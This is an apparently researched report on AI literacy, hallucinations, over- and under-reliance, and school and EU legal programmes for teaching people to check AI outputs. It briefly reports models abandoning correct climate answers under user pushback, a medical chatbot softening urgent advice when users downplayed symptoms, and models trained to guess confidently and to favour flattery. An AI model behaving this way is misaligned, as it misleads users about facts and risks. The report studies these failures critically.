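# AI literacy and the checking of AI outputs as the human side of alignment

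## Why human judgment of AI outputs counts as part of alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want, without harmful side effects. Developers do most of it before release by choosing training data, writing principles for a system to follow, and asking people to compare its answers so that further training favours the better ones. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill that people without technical training need to understand, use and critically judge such systems. Some researchers, many of them in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), argue that AI literacy is also part of alignment, because the effect of an AI output depends partly on what the person who receives it does next.

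### The bidirectional framework

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. It sorts 411 publications by topic, selected from 34,213 that appeared from January 2019 to January 2024. It concludes that much of the literature treats alignment as a one-way job that ends once a system's objectives match those of humans. It proposes bidirectional human-AI alignment instead, which joins two processes. "Align AI to Humans" is the conventional work, in which people specify values and developers build them into systems. "Align Humans to AI" concerns how people adjust their thinking and behaviour, and its stated aim is to support them in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements".

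The human side of alignment includes AI literacy and critical thinking, which concern how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. People learn through education and training, which range from general literacy for those with little technical background to full courses. They also learn through sense-making, in which they use explanations and visualisations to work out why a system returned what it did. Critical thinking includes deciding how far to trust and rely on a system, and auditing systems already in use for bias, privacy violations and other faults. It also includes recalibration, in which people revise their picture of the AI so that their confidence matches its capability and track record.

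Shen and colleagues found education in AI literacy "under-investigated". Most studies of how people adjust to AI tried to explain particular decisions, and few taught people general skills for using and questioning a system. The review stops in January 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when the field had hardly begun to study chatbots. Interest in the framework has grown since. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 submissions to a 2025 workshop on it, which suggests demand among researchers but doesn't show that literacy works.

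"Aligning humans to AI" is meant to include teaching people to question AI, though the phrase sounds like training them to obey it. *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (Shen, 2025), a chapter on schools, calls for students who question automated feedback and for systems whose recommendations users can override or appeal. It describes the goal as "informed skepticism rather than passive compliance". *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the framework, also changes the phrase to aligning humans "with" AI.

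The definition still includes the word "adapting", however, and a person can adapt to a system by deferring to it. Other researchers use the language of bidirectional alignment more loosely. In *Co-Alignment* (2025), it means that human and AI both change during collaboration. The paper reports better joint performance in tests that used surrogates instead of human subjects, and acknowledges that the method raises ethical questions about AI systems that shape human behaviour. Shen's framework can account for this concern. A conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, lists four roles for people: designers, overseers, collaborators, and subjects who are vulnerable to persuasion, bias and manipulation. Literacy in the sense of critique is meant to protect people in the last role.

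The argument for counting human judgment as part of alignment is based on the difference between outputs and outcomes. Shen and colleagues start from an earlier definition, in which an aligned AI produces the outcomes its creator or user intended. A developer can test outputs in a laboratory, but an outcome also includes what a doctor, a driver or a recruiter does with the output. One could object that this is just user education. Little is lost by reserving the word "alignment" for work on the AI, provided people are also taught to judge its outputs. The main risk of the broader definition is that people may treat improving the AI and teaching its users as interchangeable.

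### Why a fluent answer can be false

The need for human judgment is clearest with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. A large language model generates text from statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns roughly which strings of words are likely in that writing. In post-training, developers refine the model, often aiming to make it more truthful and useful.

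Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent, plausible statements that are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation of where such errors come from is mathematical. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn from the training distribution, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Then sort them with the model itself, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

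error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which they argue is small after pretraining. A model that cannot sort true statements from false ones will therefore also generate false ones. Birthdays show why. They follow no pattern that a model could learn, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny and the bound bites. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

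Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more on average than an admission of ignorance. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests end up with models that guess, so an exact date or a confident tone is poor evidence that an answer is true. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the field scores its models, but no user can make that change.

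AI models still make frequent errors on some kinds of question. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports research in which major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. That figure comes from one set of questions and is weak evidence of the error rate in a typical conversation, but it shows why a single impression of AI's reliability will mislead people as they move from one subject to another.

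### Three kinds of reliance

What a person does with an output can go wrong in two directions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the standard terms.

- Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong. A traveller asks a chatbot whether a trip requires a visa, gets a mistaken "no", and books the flight.
- Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right. A driver ignores a navigation app's correct warning about a closed road and has to turn back.
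- Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A parent helping with homework keeps a chatbot's sound explanation of fractions and throws out its worked answer, which fails when the parent redoes the sum.

Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell right outputs from wrong ones and act accordingly, and researchers have formulas for scoring how well people do this. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude inside a person, from reliance, an action that others can observe and measure. A user may distrust a chatbot and still paste its answer into a report because the deadline is near.

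Over-reliance understandably gets most of the attention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that under-reliance can do as much harm, and that some users hesitate to accept predictions even from models substantially more accurate than humans. The patient could be just as badly off if the doctor dismissed a correct diagnosis.

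Language model outputs are also harder to classify as right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that they can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. Someone reading a page of advice with nine sound paragraphs and one false one has to do more than accept or reject the whole page.

### Counting accepted errors

The argument that links literacy to alignment fits into a short formula:

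accepted errors = number of outputs × error rate × acceptance rate of wrong outputs

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 4% of them are wrong, and users accept half of the wrong ones. Twenty errors get through. If the developer halves the error rate, ten get through. If users instead learn to catch half of the errors they used to miss, ten also get through. If both happen, the two reductions multiply and only five get through, which is a good argument for putting system improvements and user judgment in one framework.

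The formula also shows that teaching matters less when AI systems make fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.4%, the same improvement in users' judgment prevents one accepted error per thousand answers instead of ten. But even a low error rate produces many errors when many people use AI. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) states that more than one billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If each of them received one answer a month, 0.4% of the answers were wrong, and users accepted half of the wrong ones, they would still accept two million errors every month.

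These calculations treat the three factors as independent, but they are not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* observes that people who use a highly accurate system may accept everything it suggests. They will usually be right, but they have stopped judging the outputs for themselves. If a developer halves the error rate and users respond by accepting twice the share of wrong outputs, the number of accepted errors does not change.

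Users can also raise the error rate. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models tested abandoned accurate climate answers after users pushed back. Simply advising users to "challenge the AI" can therefore backfire, because a user who disputes a correct answer to test it may end up with a false one and take the change as proof that the first answer was wrong. Scepticism helps only if it leads the user to check evidence outside the conversation.

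The formula gives a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose the same weight. It also leaves out the harm of under-reliance, so a user who rejected every output would score a perfect zero while losing all the benefit of the right ones. AI literacy therefore has to help users tell right outputs from wrong ones; general suspicion is not enough.

The formula also leaves out people who never see the output. Shen and colleagues count them among the "humans" of their framework, and cite biased hiring algorithms that perpetuate discrimination. When a recruiter accepts an unfair ranking, it harms applicants who had no chance to check it. Teaching applicants about AI might help them ask for an explanation or complain, but it could not have prevented the error. Even a well-taught recruiter sees one ranking at a time and may miss a bias that appears only across thousands of applications, so finding it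 requires an audit of the whole system.

### The educational side of alignment

Human judgment also affects alignment through training. A tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues describes a common method in which people rank a model's outputs from best to worst, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the first model to earn high predicted scores. If the people doing the ranking prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, the training rewards the falsehood. This risk deserves attention because, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) accordingly treats help with verifying and evaluating outputs as part of alignment, which it calls "evaluation alignment". It focuses on providing that help through screen design,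 because even knowledgeable evaluators have limited cognitive capacity.

*Positive Alignment* argues most directly for teaching. Its authors work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the prevention of harm "negative alignment" and argue that developers should also build systems that support human flourishing. Such alignment, they write, "includes an educational dimension". They compare AI literacy to psychological literacy, which societies invest in to help people handle their emotions and biases. Users need to know broadly what AI systems are and are not, how developers train them, where their blind spots lie and what incentives shape them. Without that knowledge, they argue, even a system built with good intentions can lead to dependency, manipulation or misplaced trust.

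This goes further than counting accepted errors. A person who hands every decision to a system that is always right accepts no errors but still gives up the habit of judging, which Laukkonen and colleagues count as a loss. One measure of success they favour is whether a system helps users finish a task while also building their skill to do or supervise it alone. As an argument for literacy programmes, though, the passage relies on an analogy and cites no trial of teaching. Knowing how developers train a model may not help someone notice a wrong date in its output.

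The framework and the formula give reasons to expect that AI literacy could reduce harm. They don't settle whether anyone can measure literacy in a way that predicts how people treat a wrong answer, or whether teaching it changes what people accept. They also don't settle who should be responsible for catching errors. The companies that make the systems can lower the error rate for everyone at once, and critics charge that educating users shifts responsibility away from those companies.

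## What AI literacy programmes teach and who must provide them

Educators began to discuss lessons about AI well before chatbots existed. In 2016, researchers in Austria proposed teaching AI concepts from kindergarten, according to The Star's *AI literacy is trending in schools. Here's why* (2026). "AI literacy" is now the name of school lessons, company courses and a duty in European law. These have less in common than the name suggests, and only some of the teaching concerns deciding whether to accept an AI's answer.

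### From recognising AI to judging its outputs

In *What is AI Literacy?*, Long and Magerko (2020) define AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Many later writers start from this definition, and Guidry, who surveyed the most-cited literature on AI literacy for higher education, treats the paper as the first major one of recent years. AI literacy requires basic computer skills but not programming. Long and Magerko argue that most people who deal with AI in daily life will never have to write code, and that a programming requirement would exclude many of them.

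Long and Magerko built their list of competencies from about 150 documents, looking for what AI experts think non-technical people should know and what those people already believe or misunderstand. Their first search found only 18 papers and eight projects on teaching AI to people without a technical background, so they added university syllabuses, textbooks and opinion polls. The list is therefore a record of expert opinion and common mistakes. Nobody had shown that people with these competencies make better decisions, and Long and Magerko offered the framework as a starting point for discussion.

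Much of the list is about recognising and classifying AI. Learners distinguish devices that use AI from those that don't, discuss what makes something intelligent, and separate "narrow" AI, which works in one domain, from "general" AI, which would rival humans across many. In the competency closest to reliance on AI, learners identify the problems AI handles well and badly, and use that knowledge to decide when to use AI and when to use human skills. They make that decision before there is any output to judge, and it depends on facts that go out of date. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that humans remained better at most tasks involving creativity or knowledge transfer, which is now a poor guide to what AI can do.

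Later frameworks put more emphasis on evaluation. A 2021 review by Ng and colleagues divided AI literacy into knowing about AI, using it, evaluating it and dealing with its ethics. In 2024 UNESCO launched two competency frameworks, one for students and one for teachers. Both are meant to help countries teach the potential and risks of AI, so that people engage with it safely, ethically and responsibly. The student framework, a guide for policy-makers, educators and curriculum developers, covers a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and the design of AI systems. These are headings for a national curriculum, so teachers still have to work out what a pupil should do with a particular wrong answer from an AI.

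The AILit Framework for primary and secondary schools is more specific. The European Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, presented the final version on 18 June 2026. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* explains that the framework is needed because 68% of teenagers already use AI, while education systems have no shared definition of AI literacy and teach it inconsistently. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft, which the two bodies had published in May 2025. Teachers and others wanted something they could use in existing lessons rather than another subject to teach, so the final version gives each competence three levels of difficulty and a classroom activity for each level. Some of the activities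 need no computer.

The AILit Framework's 19 competences fall into four domains, and each domain includes activities in which learners work with an AI output. The draft had 22 competences, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework*.

| Domain | Competences | What learners do with an output, in one activity |
|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Check restaurant recommendations against other sources |
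| Create with AI | 4 | Mark which changes to an essay came from AI feedback and which from their own thinking |
| Manage AI | 4 | Pause during a publicity campaign to compare AI-written messages with the audience's needs |
| Shape AI | 4 | Set criteria for a music recommender and compare its suggestions for different users |

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026) calls Engage with AI the "foundational domain". This domain covers what every learner should know, including how to evaluate outputs, but only one of its seven competences is mainly about whether to accept a particular output. The others deal with AI's influence on daily life, accurate language about AI, recommendation systems, energy use, bias and ethics. These are reasonable things to teach, but a school could cover most of them without pupils ever checking an AI's answer.

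### A lesson in accepting, revising and rejecting

The AILit Framework's competence on checking is "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected." At the basic level, learners find out why outputs need verification and compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has taught. At the intermediate level, they check outputs for accuracy and relevance against trusted sources. At the advanced level, they also have to defend their decision. The teacher presents several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event, and learners consult primary or secondary sources and argue for the interpretation they would include in a final report.

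In the intermediate activity, small groups plan an itinerary for a tourist visiting their hometown, and the teacher gives them AI-generated recommendations for local restaurants. Suppose the list has four entries.

- A riverside café. The café's own website and a recent map listing agree on its address and opening hours, so the group accepts the entry.
- A pizzeria, recommended for Monday lunch. It exists but closes on Mondays, so the group revises the entry and moves it to Tuesday.
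- A noodle bar. Its last reviews are two years old and another shop now has the address. The entry is outdated, and the group rejects it.
- A grill with an appealing name and a detailed description. No map, directory or review site lists it, and nobody in the class has heard of it. The group concludes that the AI made it up and rejects it.

The learners then use their own knowledge of the town to decide whether a visitor would enjoy the remaining places. The riverside café may exist and be open but be far too noisy for an elderly couple. Fact-checking would not reveal this kind of problem, because the output is accurate but wrong for the task.

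The exercise covers both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. A group over-relies on the AI if it sends the tourist to the closed noodle bar, and under-relies on it if it finds the invented grill and rejects the whole list, because the café was a sound suggestion. The option to revise is also useful, because learners who could only accept or reject a suggestion would have to drop the pizzeria or send the tourist there on the wrong day.

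This exercise is still easier than checking AI answers outside school. The teacher has told the class that the list needs checking, the learners know the town, and they have a whole lesson to check a handful of restaurants. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a drug interaction usually has no such knowledge to draw on, and nobody tells them which answer needs checking. If each entry takes five minutes, checking four restaurants takes 20 minutes, and few people would do that for every answer they receive in a day.

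People therefore also need to decide which outputs to check. The framework comes closest to this in Manage AI, where advanced learners "establish checkpoints" in a project, compare progress with agreed criteria and change the division of work if the AI's contribution is misleading or off-target. A team might decide at the start to verify every statistic in a leaflet but only skim the slogans. This is more realistic than checking everything, but the team has to judge where errors are likely and where they would do harm, which is hard to teach in general terms.

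### Using AI, understanding it and deciding against it

The term "AI literacy" covers three aims, which causes much of the confusion about it. Some lessons teach people to use AI tools well, some explain how the tools work, and some encourage people to ask whether they should use AI at all. A programme can do one of these thoroughly and neglect the other two.

Lessons on using AI mostly teach learners how to give it instructions. In one AILit Framework activity, learners see two versions of a prompt (the text a user types into an AI system) that ask for feedback on the same idea. They compare the responses and work out which features of the better prompt, such as context or constraints, explain the difference. The Star reports that some schools teach students to prompt chatbots and then examine the responses, while others have them build their own apps with AI.

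Children can start learning how AI works at a young age. Education Week's *'It's Not Magic'* (2025) describes a teacher who introduced pupils in the fourth and fifth grades (roughly ages nine to 11) to the history of AI, then asked Google's Gemini chatbot to write a story from their suggestions so that they could watch it work. The AILit Framework includes an activity on sorting rubbish that explains the difference between programmed rules and machine learning without a computer. Learners first consider why random guesses would sort rubbish badly. They then give a classmate, who plays a robot, fixed rules for sorting pictures of rubbish, and watch what happens when a picture doesn't fit the rules. Finally, they discuss how a system could use patterns in collected data instead.

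Other lessons on how AI works are more debatable. Learners practise replacing phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands" with descriptions that don't attribute human traits to software. This may well discourage misplaced trust in a friendly chatbot. But the framework's background notes for teachers also say that AI lacks critical thinking, context and originality and only simulates them. Researchers dispute parts of that, and a student who believes that AI cannot reason may dismiss a correct argument because it came from AI.

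The final framework gives more prominence to the question of whether to use AI at all. Rowe writes that learners should recognise that refusing AI or limiting its use can be a responsible, informed choice. In one activity, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and learners walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice to classmates in other corners and move if someone persuades them. In an advanced activity, learners split essay-writing into steps, from choosing a topic to proofreading, and decide which steps need their own voice and reasoning.

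The formula for accepted errors helps to separate these aims. A single user might, as in the earlier example, accept 20 of the 40 wrong answers among 1,000. Better prompts might cut the error rate from 4% to 2%. But if the better results lead the user to ask twice as many questions, they will still accept 20 wrong answers (2,000 × 2% × 50%). They get 1,000 more answers with the same number of accepted errors, which may be worthwhile, but they are no better at spotting a wrong answer.

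Deciding not to use AI for some questions reduces the number of outputs. Suppose that half of the original 40 wrong answers come from 100 questions on a subject where the system is weak. A user who knows this and looks those questions up elsewhere would accept 10 errors instead of 20, but would give up 80 right answers and spend time looking things up. Knowing how AI works doesn't directly change any term in the formula. It can give people a reason to check or help them guess where a system is weak, but they still have to act on it. Checking lowers the share of wrong outputs that people accept, yet a course can leave it out and still be called AI literacy.

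### What American schools are teaching

In the United States, programmes mix the aims, and what students learn depends heavily on where they live. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report from August, describes a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool to create a map of the world. The tool labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and gave dozens of other countries misspelled or meaningless names. The audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff, who runs AI for Education, an organisation that helps schools write AI policies and train staff, recommended the demonstration for any class that trusts AI too much.

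The map is memorable and takes a minute to produce, but its errors are unlike the ones that matter most, because anyone who can spell the countries' names can see them. A false birthday or an invented academic study looks just like a real one, and a student who has learned to expect gibberish may be more inclined to trust an answer that reads well. The demonstration also depends on a tool that draws maps badly. If a newer tool labels every country correctly, the class may decide to trust it with everything else.

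Charleston's course for students goes further. It uses familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, to show that answers may include made-up studies presented with complete confidence. It tells students to "always verify any factual information" they get from generative AI and warns them not to share personal details, because companies may store conversations, train on them or leak them. The advice to verify is sound for a research paper, but no one will check every fact in everyday use, and the advice doesn't cover how to choose what to verify first.

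The district, which has 50,000 students, wrote its own policy because South Carolina had published no official guidance. Thirty-seven states had published guidance by August 2026, according to Gecker and Bynum. Schools can choose whether to follow such guidance, so the figure is a poor measure of how many students have had a lesson on AI. One example of state guidance is the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *North Carolina AI guidance* (2024), which recommends ways to use generative AI responsibly in public schools. The department calls it a "living document" and updates it as needed.

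Utah has done more than most states. In 2024 its board of education appointed Matt Winters as an AI specialist, the first full-time state post of its kind, and Maine, West Virginia and Georgia have since created similar ones. Over the past year Winters led training for more than 7,000 teachers, nearly a third of Utah's public school teachers. The training begins with how AI works, bias, hallucinations, ethics and privacy, and teachers can then take courses on particular tools. State law requires every district to have an AI policy by July 2027, but that requirement does not oblige districts to teach AI literacy.

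Money partly explains the differences between states and districts. In Utah, a travelling team of eight gave more than 150 AI literacy sessions on a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider, or roughly $3,300 a session if it spent the whole grant. Poorer districts elsewhere may not find such a donor, and Gecker and Bynum report concern that students there will get less attention as a result.

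Some students may instead learn to check claims in media literacy lessons. Comparing a claim with an independent source is much the same skill whether the claim came from a website or a chatbot. Education Week's *Schools Play Game of Media Literacy Catch-Up as AI Use Rises* (2026) cites a report by the nonprofit Media Literacy Now that at least half of US states have passed laws to promote media literacy, 11 of them with new legislation since January 2024. But media literacy isn't always a required course either.

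The federal government has encouraged AI literacy without making it compulsory. The New York Times' *A.I. Literacy Is the New Drivers Ed at This Newark School* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 urging schools to teach "foundational A.I. literacy" from kindergarten. The order also set up a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students. States and local districts control what American schools teach, so the order's effect depends on how they respond. Supporters hope the lessons will help students learn, prepare them for jobs and help the country compete with China, but none of those goals requires students to become good at rejecting wrong answers.

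OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have moved to fill the gap by offering schools training in how to use their tools. Anthropic's AI Fluency course, developed with the academics Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, teaches four abilities: delegation (deciding what work to give to AI), description (explaining clearly what one wants), discernment (judging what comes back) and diligence (taking responsibility for how one uses it). The course covers more than prompting, and discernment is close to the accept, revise or reject decision in the AILit Framework. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told the Associated Press that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it", but companies that sell AI have little commercial reason to emphasise that.

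### The legal duty in the European Union

European law makes some AI literacy training compulsory at work rather than in the classroom. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them in their work. If a bank buys a chatbot for its call centre, the company that built it is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

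Article 4 of the Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. It didn't define "sufficient", so a company couldn't know when it had done enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage companies to train their staff, which would have made the training voluntary.

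The European Parliament and the member states' governments kept the duty but softened it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify the AI Act, replaced Article 4 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". They must consider each staff member's technical knowledge, experience and training, the context in which the AI will be used, and the people on whom it will be used. Under a new provision, they don't have to guarantee that any one person reaches a "specific level" of literacy.

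Under the old wording, an authority could in principle have argued that a company's staff still knew too little after taking a course. Under the new wording, the company has to show that it took suitable steps, not that they achieved a particular result. The regulation's preamble says strict obligations didn't suit every kind of company and added to the burden on smaller ones in particular. It cites data on that burden but gives no figures. It also says AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the legal obligations and possible penalties, which is a hope about how companies will behave when the law requires less of them. AI Campus, a German learning platform that offers free courses to help companies comply, welcomed the change in *EU AI Act* (2026) as a pragmatic adjustment that kept the duty in place.

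The new article also requires the Commission and member states to support companies' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. The preamble suggests that governments could draw on existing frameworks, including the AILit Framework. That framework is for schoolchildren, so it would be an odd fit for a hospital or an insurance company. The European think tank interface argues in a policy brief that workplaces need a further method to turn such frameworks into training for particular roles. It proposes three tiers, based on how a person interacts with AI and what the consequences could be. Under this approach, an employee who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails would need much less training than one who uses AI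 to screen job applicants.

*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 4 applies to organisations of every size in every sector, including those that only use general-purpose chatbots. Besides employees, the article covers contractors and service providers who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf. A freelance recruiter who ranks applicants with a client's AI tool would therefore be covered.

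Article 4 of the AI Act doesn't require employers to train job applicants affected by their use of AI. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons" as well as providers and deployers, but an employer only has to consider applicants when it decides what its recruiters should learn. Similarly, a bank must support the AI literacy of the staff who run its chatbot, but Article 4 doesn't require it to teach the customers who ask the chatbot about their mortgages. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home for private purposes isn't a deployer and isn't using it for an employer, so Article 4 doesn't provide for their training either. Much of the everyday reliance on chatbots is private use like this, and school programmes will not reach the adults among these users.

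Even for staff, the law doesn't specify what training must cover. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests three stages: the basics of data and AI, with an overview of technologies, opportunities and risks; the organisation's own systems and their legal classification; and training for particular roles. The regulator stresses that this list is neither binding nor exhaustive. It doesn't mention practice in checking outputs, although a company could include that under specific risks or role-specific training. An organisation could follow the suggestions closely and still have staff who can explain what a large language model is but have never checked one of its answers against a source.

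Enforcement is light. Companies don't need to use standard courses, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer, and the Bundesnetzagentur says supervisors won't routinely check training measures in advance. National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office share the job of supervising compliance with the AI Act. For the systems within its remit, the AI Office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. But the Act as adopted in 2024 set no specific maximum fine for a breach of Article 4 and left penalties to the member states.

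The greater legal risk may come after something has gone wrong. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. If an untrained clerk accepts a false AI summary of a customer's file and the customer loses money, the company would have to explain why it let the clerk use the system without training. The regulator therefore recommends that organisations record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part. It also advises them to evaluate whether the training met its objectives, but Article 4 does not require them to test whether staff can spot a false summary.

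## How people check an AI output and why they miss errors

Catching a false answer takes several steps. A user decides whether to ask an AI, words the request, notices or misses a reason for doubt, chooses how to check the answer, and then accepts, corrects or rejects it. Each step needs a different skill, and a mistake at any of them can let an error through.

In a hypothetical case, a freelance translator asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the full cost of a new laptop from this year's taxable income. If she gets an incorrect yes and acts on it, she will owe $500 in back tax and penalties.

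### Deciding to ask and wording the question

The translator could have gone straight to the tax authority's website. Choosing well between AI and the website requires a realistic idea of what AI adds, and many people lack one even for trivial tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 people on short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group said how they would prefer to do the tasks, and chose AI for 33% of them. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. On the easier versions the gap was wider, with 20% choosing AI in the first group and 38% using it in the second. Because the studies compared averages from different groups, they can't show how far any one person misjudged their own habits.

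People also overestimated how much time AI would save. They expected it to save about 56 seconds a task, but it saved less than eight, and on the easier tasks it made them ten seconds slower. Using AI also made people more likely to choose it again. Those assigned to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it. Needless requests also produce more outputs that could be wrong.

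Some people rely on AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 216 university students who were assigned to use ChatGPT during short quizzes in autumn 2023, when it was still unfamiliar to many students. Thirty-four never used it, and the rest relied on it little. Students who began with an unproductive approach often stuck with that approach.

Once people decide to ask an AI, they have to give it the facts it needs, which is hard when they don't know which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which 1,298 UK adults assessed medical scenarios as if they were at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant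 conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

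The transcripts help show where the errors arose. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some of the errors arose before the user had anything to judge. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Users also did poorly at picking out the good suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than if they had copied down everything the model mentioned.

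All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. Better models might ask for the missing facts. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Versions that interviewed the user before offering a diagnosis were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. But the study scored the AI's list of possible diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so it addresses only the first of the two losses Bean and colleagues found.

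People with some training may suffer less from either problem. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 medical students in which those with access to a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a sensible diagnosis.

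Users can also steer an AI towards a wrong answer by how they describe their situation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a medical version of the chatbot, in which some prompts mentioned relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the chatbot much more likely to change its advice, mostly towards less urgent care. If the translator asks "I can deduct all of it, can't I?", she risks steering the AI in the same way.

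### Noticing a reason for doubt

People check an answer only when they have some reason to. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI to get something done, focusing on chatbots that speak for a company, hospital or other organisation. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it) from reliance. A person can be sceptical and not check, or check and still miss the error. Nearly all of the 18 studies it tabulates measured reliance, and only two looked at scepticism. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how often people accept wrong answers, but much less about whether those people doubted them.

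Users may doubt an answer because it is implausible or contradicts something they know, or because they know that AI often gets that type of content wrong, such as citations or policy details. They seem to rely heavily on the answer itself. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. A little over half of their comments described intuitive judgments, most often that an answer seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Such judgments can catch nonsense, but a fluent false answer doesn't seem wrong in these ways. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

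Doubting an answer because of its type of content would work better against fluent errors, because the answer doesn't have to look wrong. The translator might know that chatbots often confuse tax years, and check the rule even if the explanation sounds convincing. There is little evidence for this. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people check risky and safe kinds of content. In one trial they cite, the general warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students responded to diagnostic advice, which is unsurprising because the warning applies equally to every answer.

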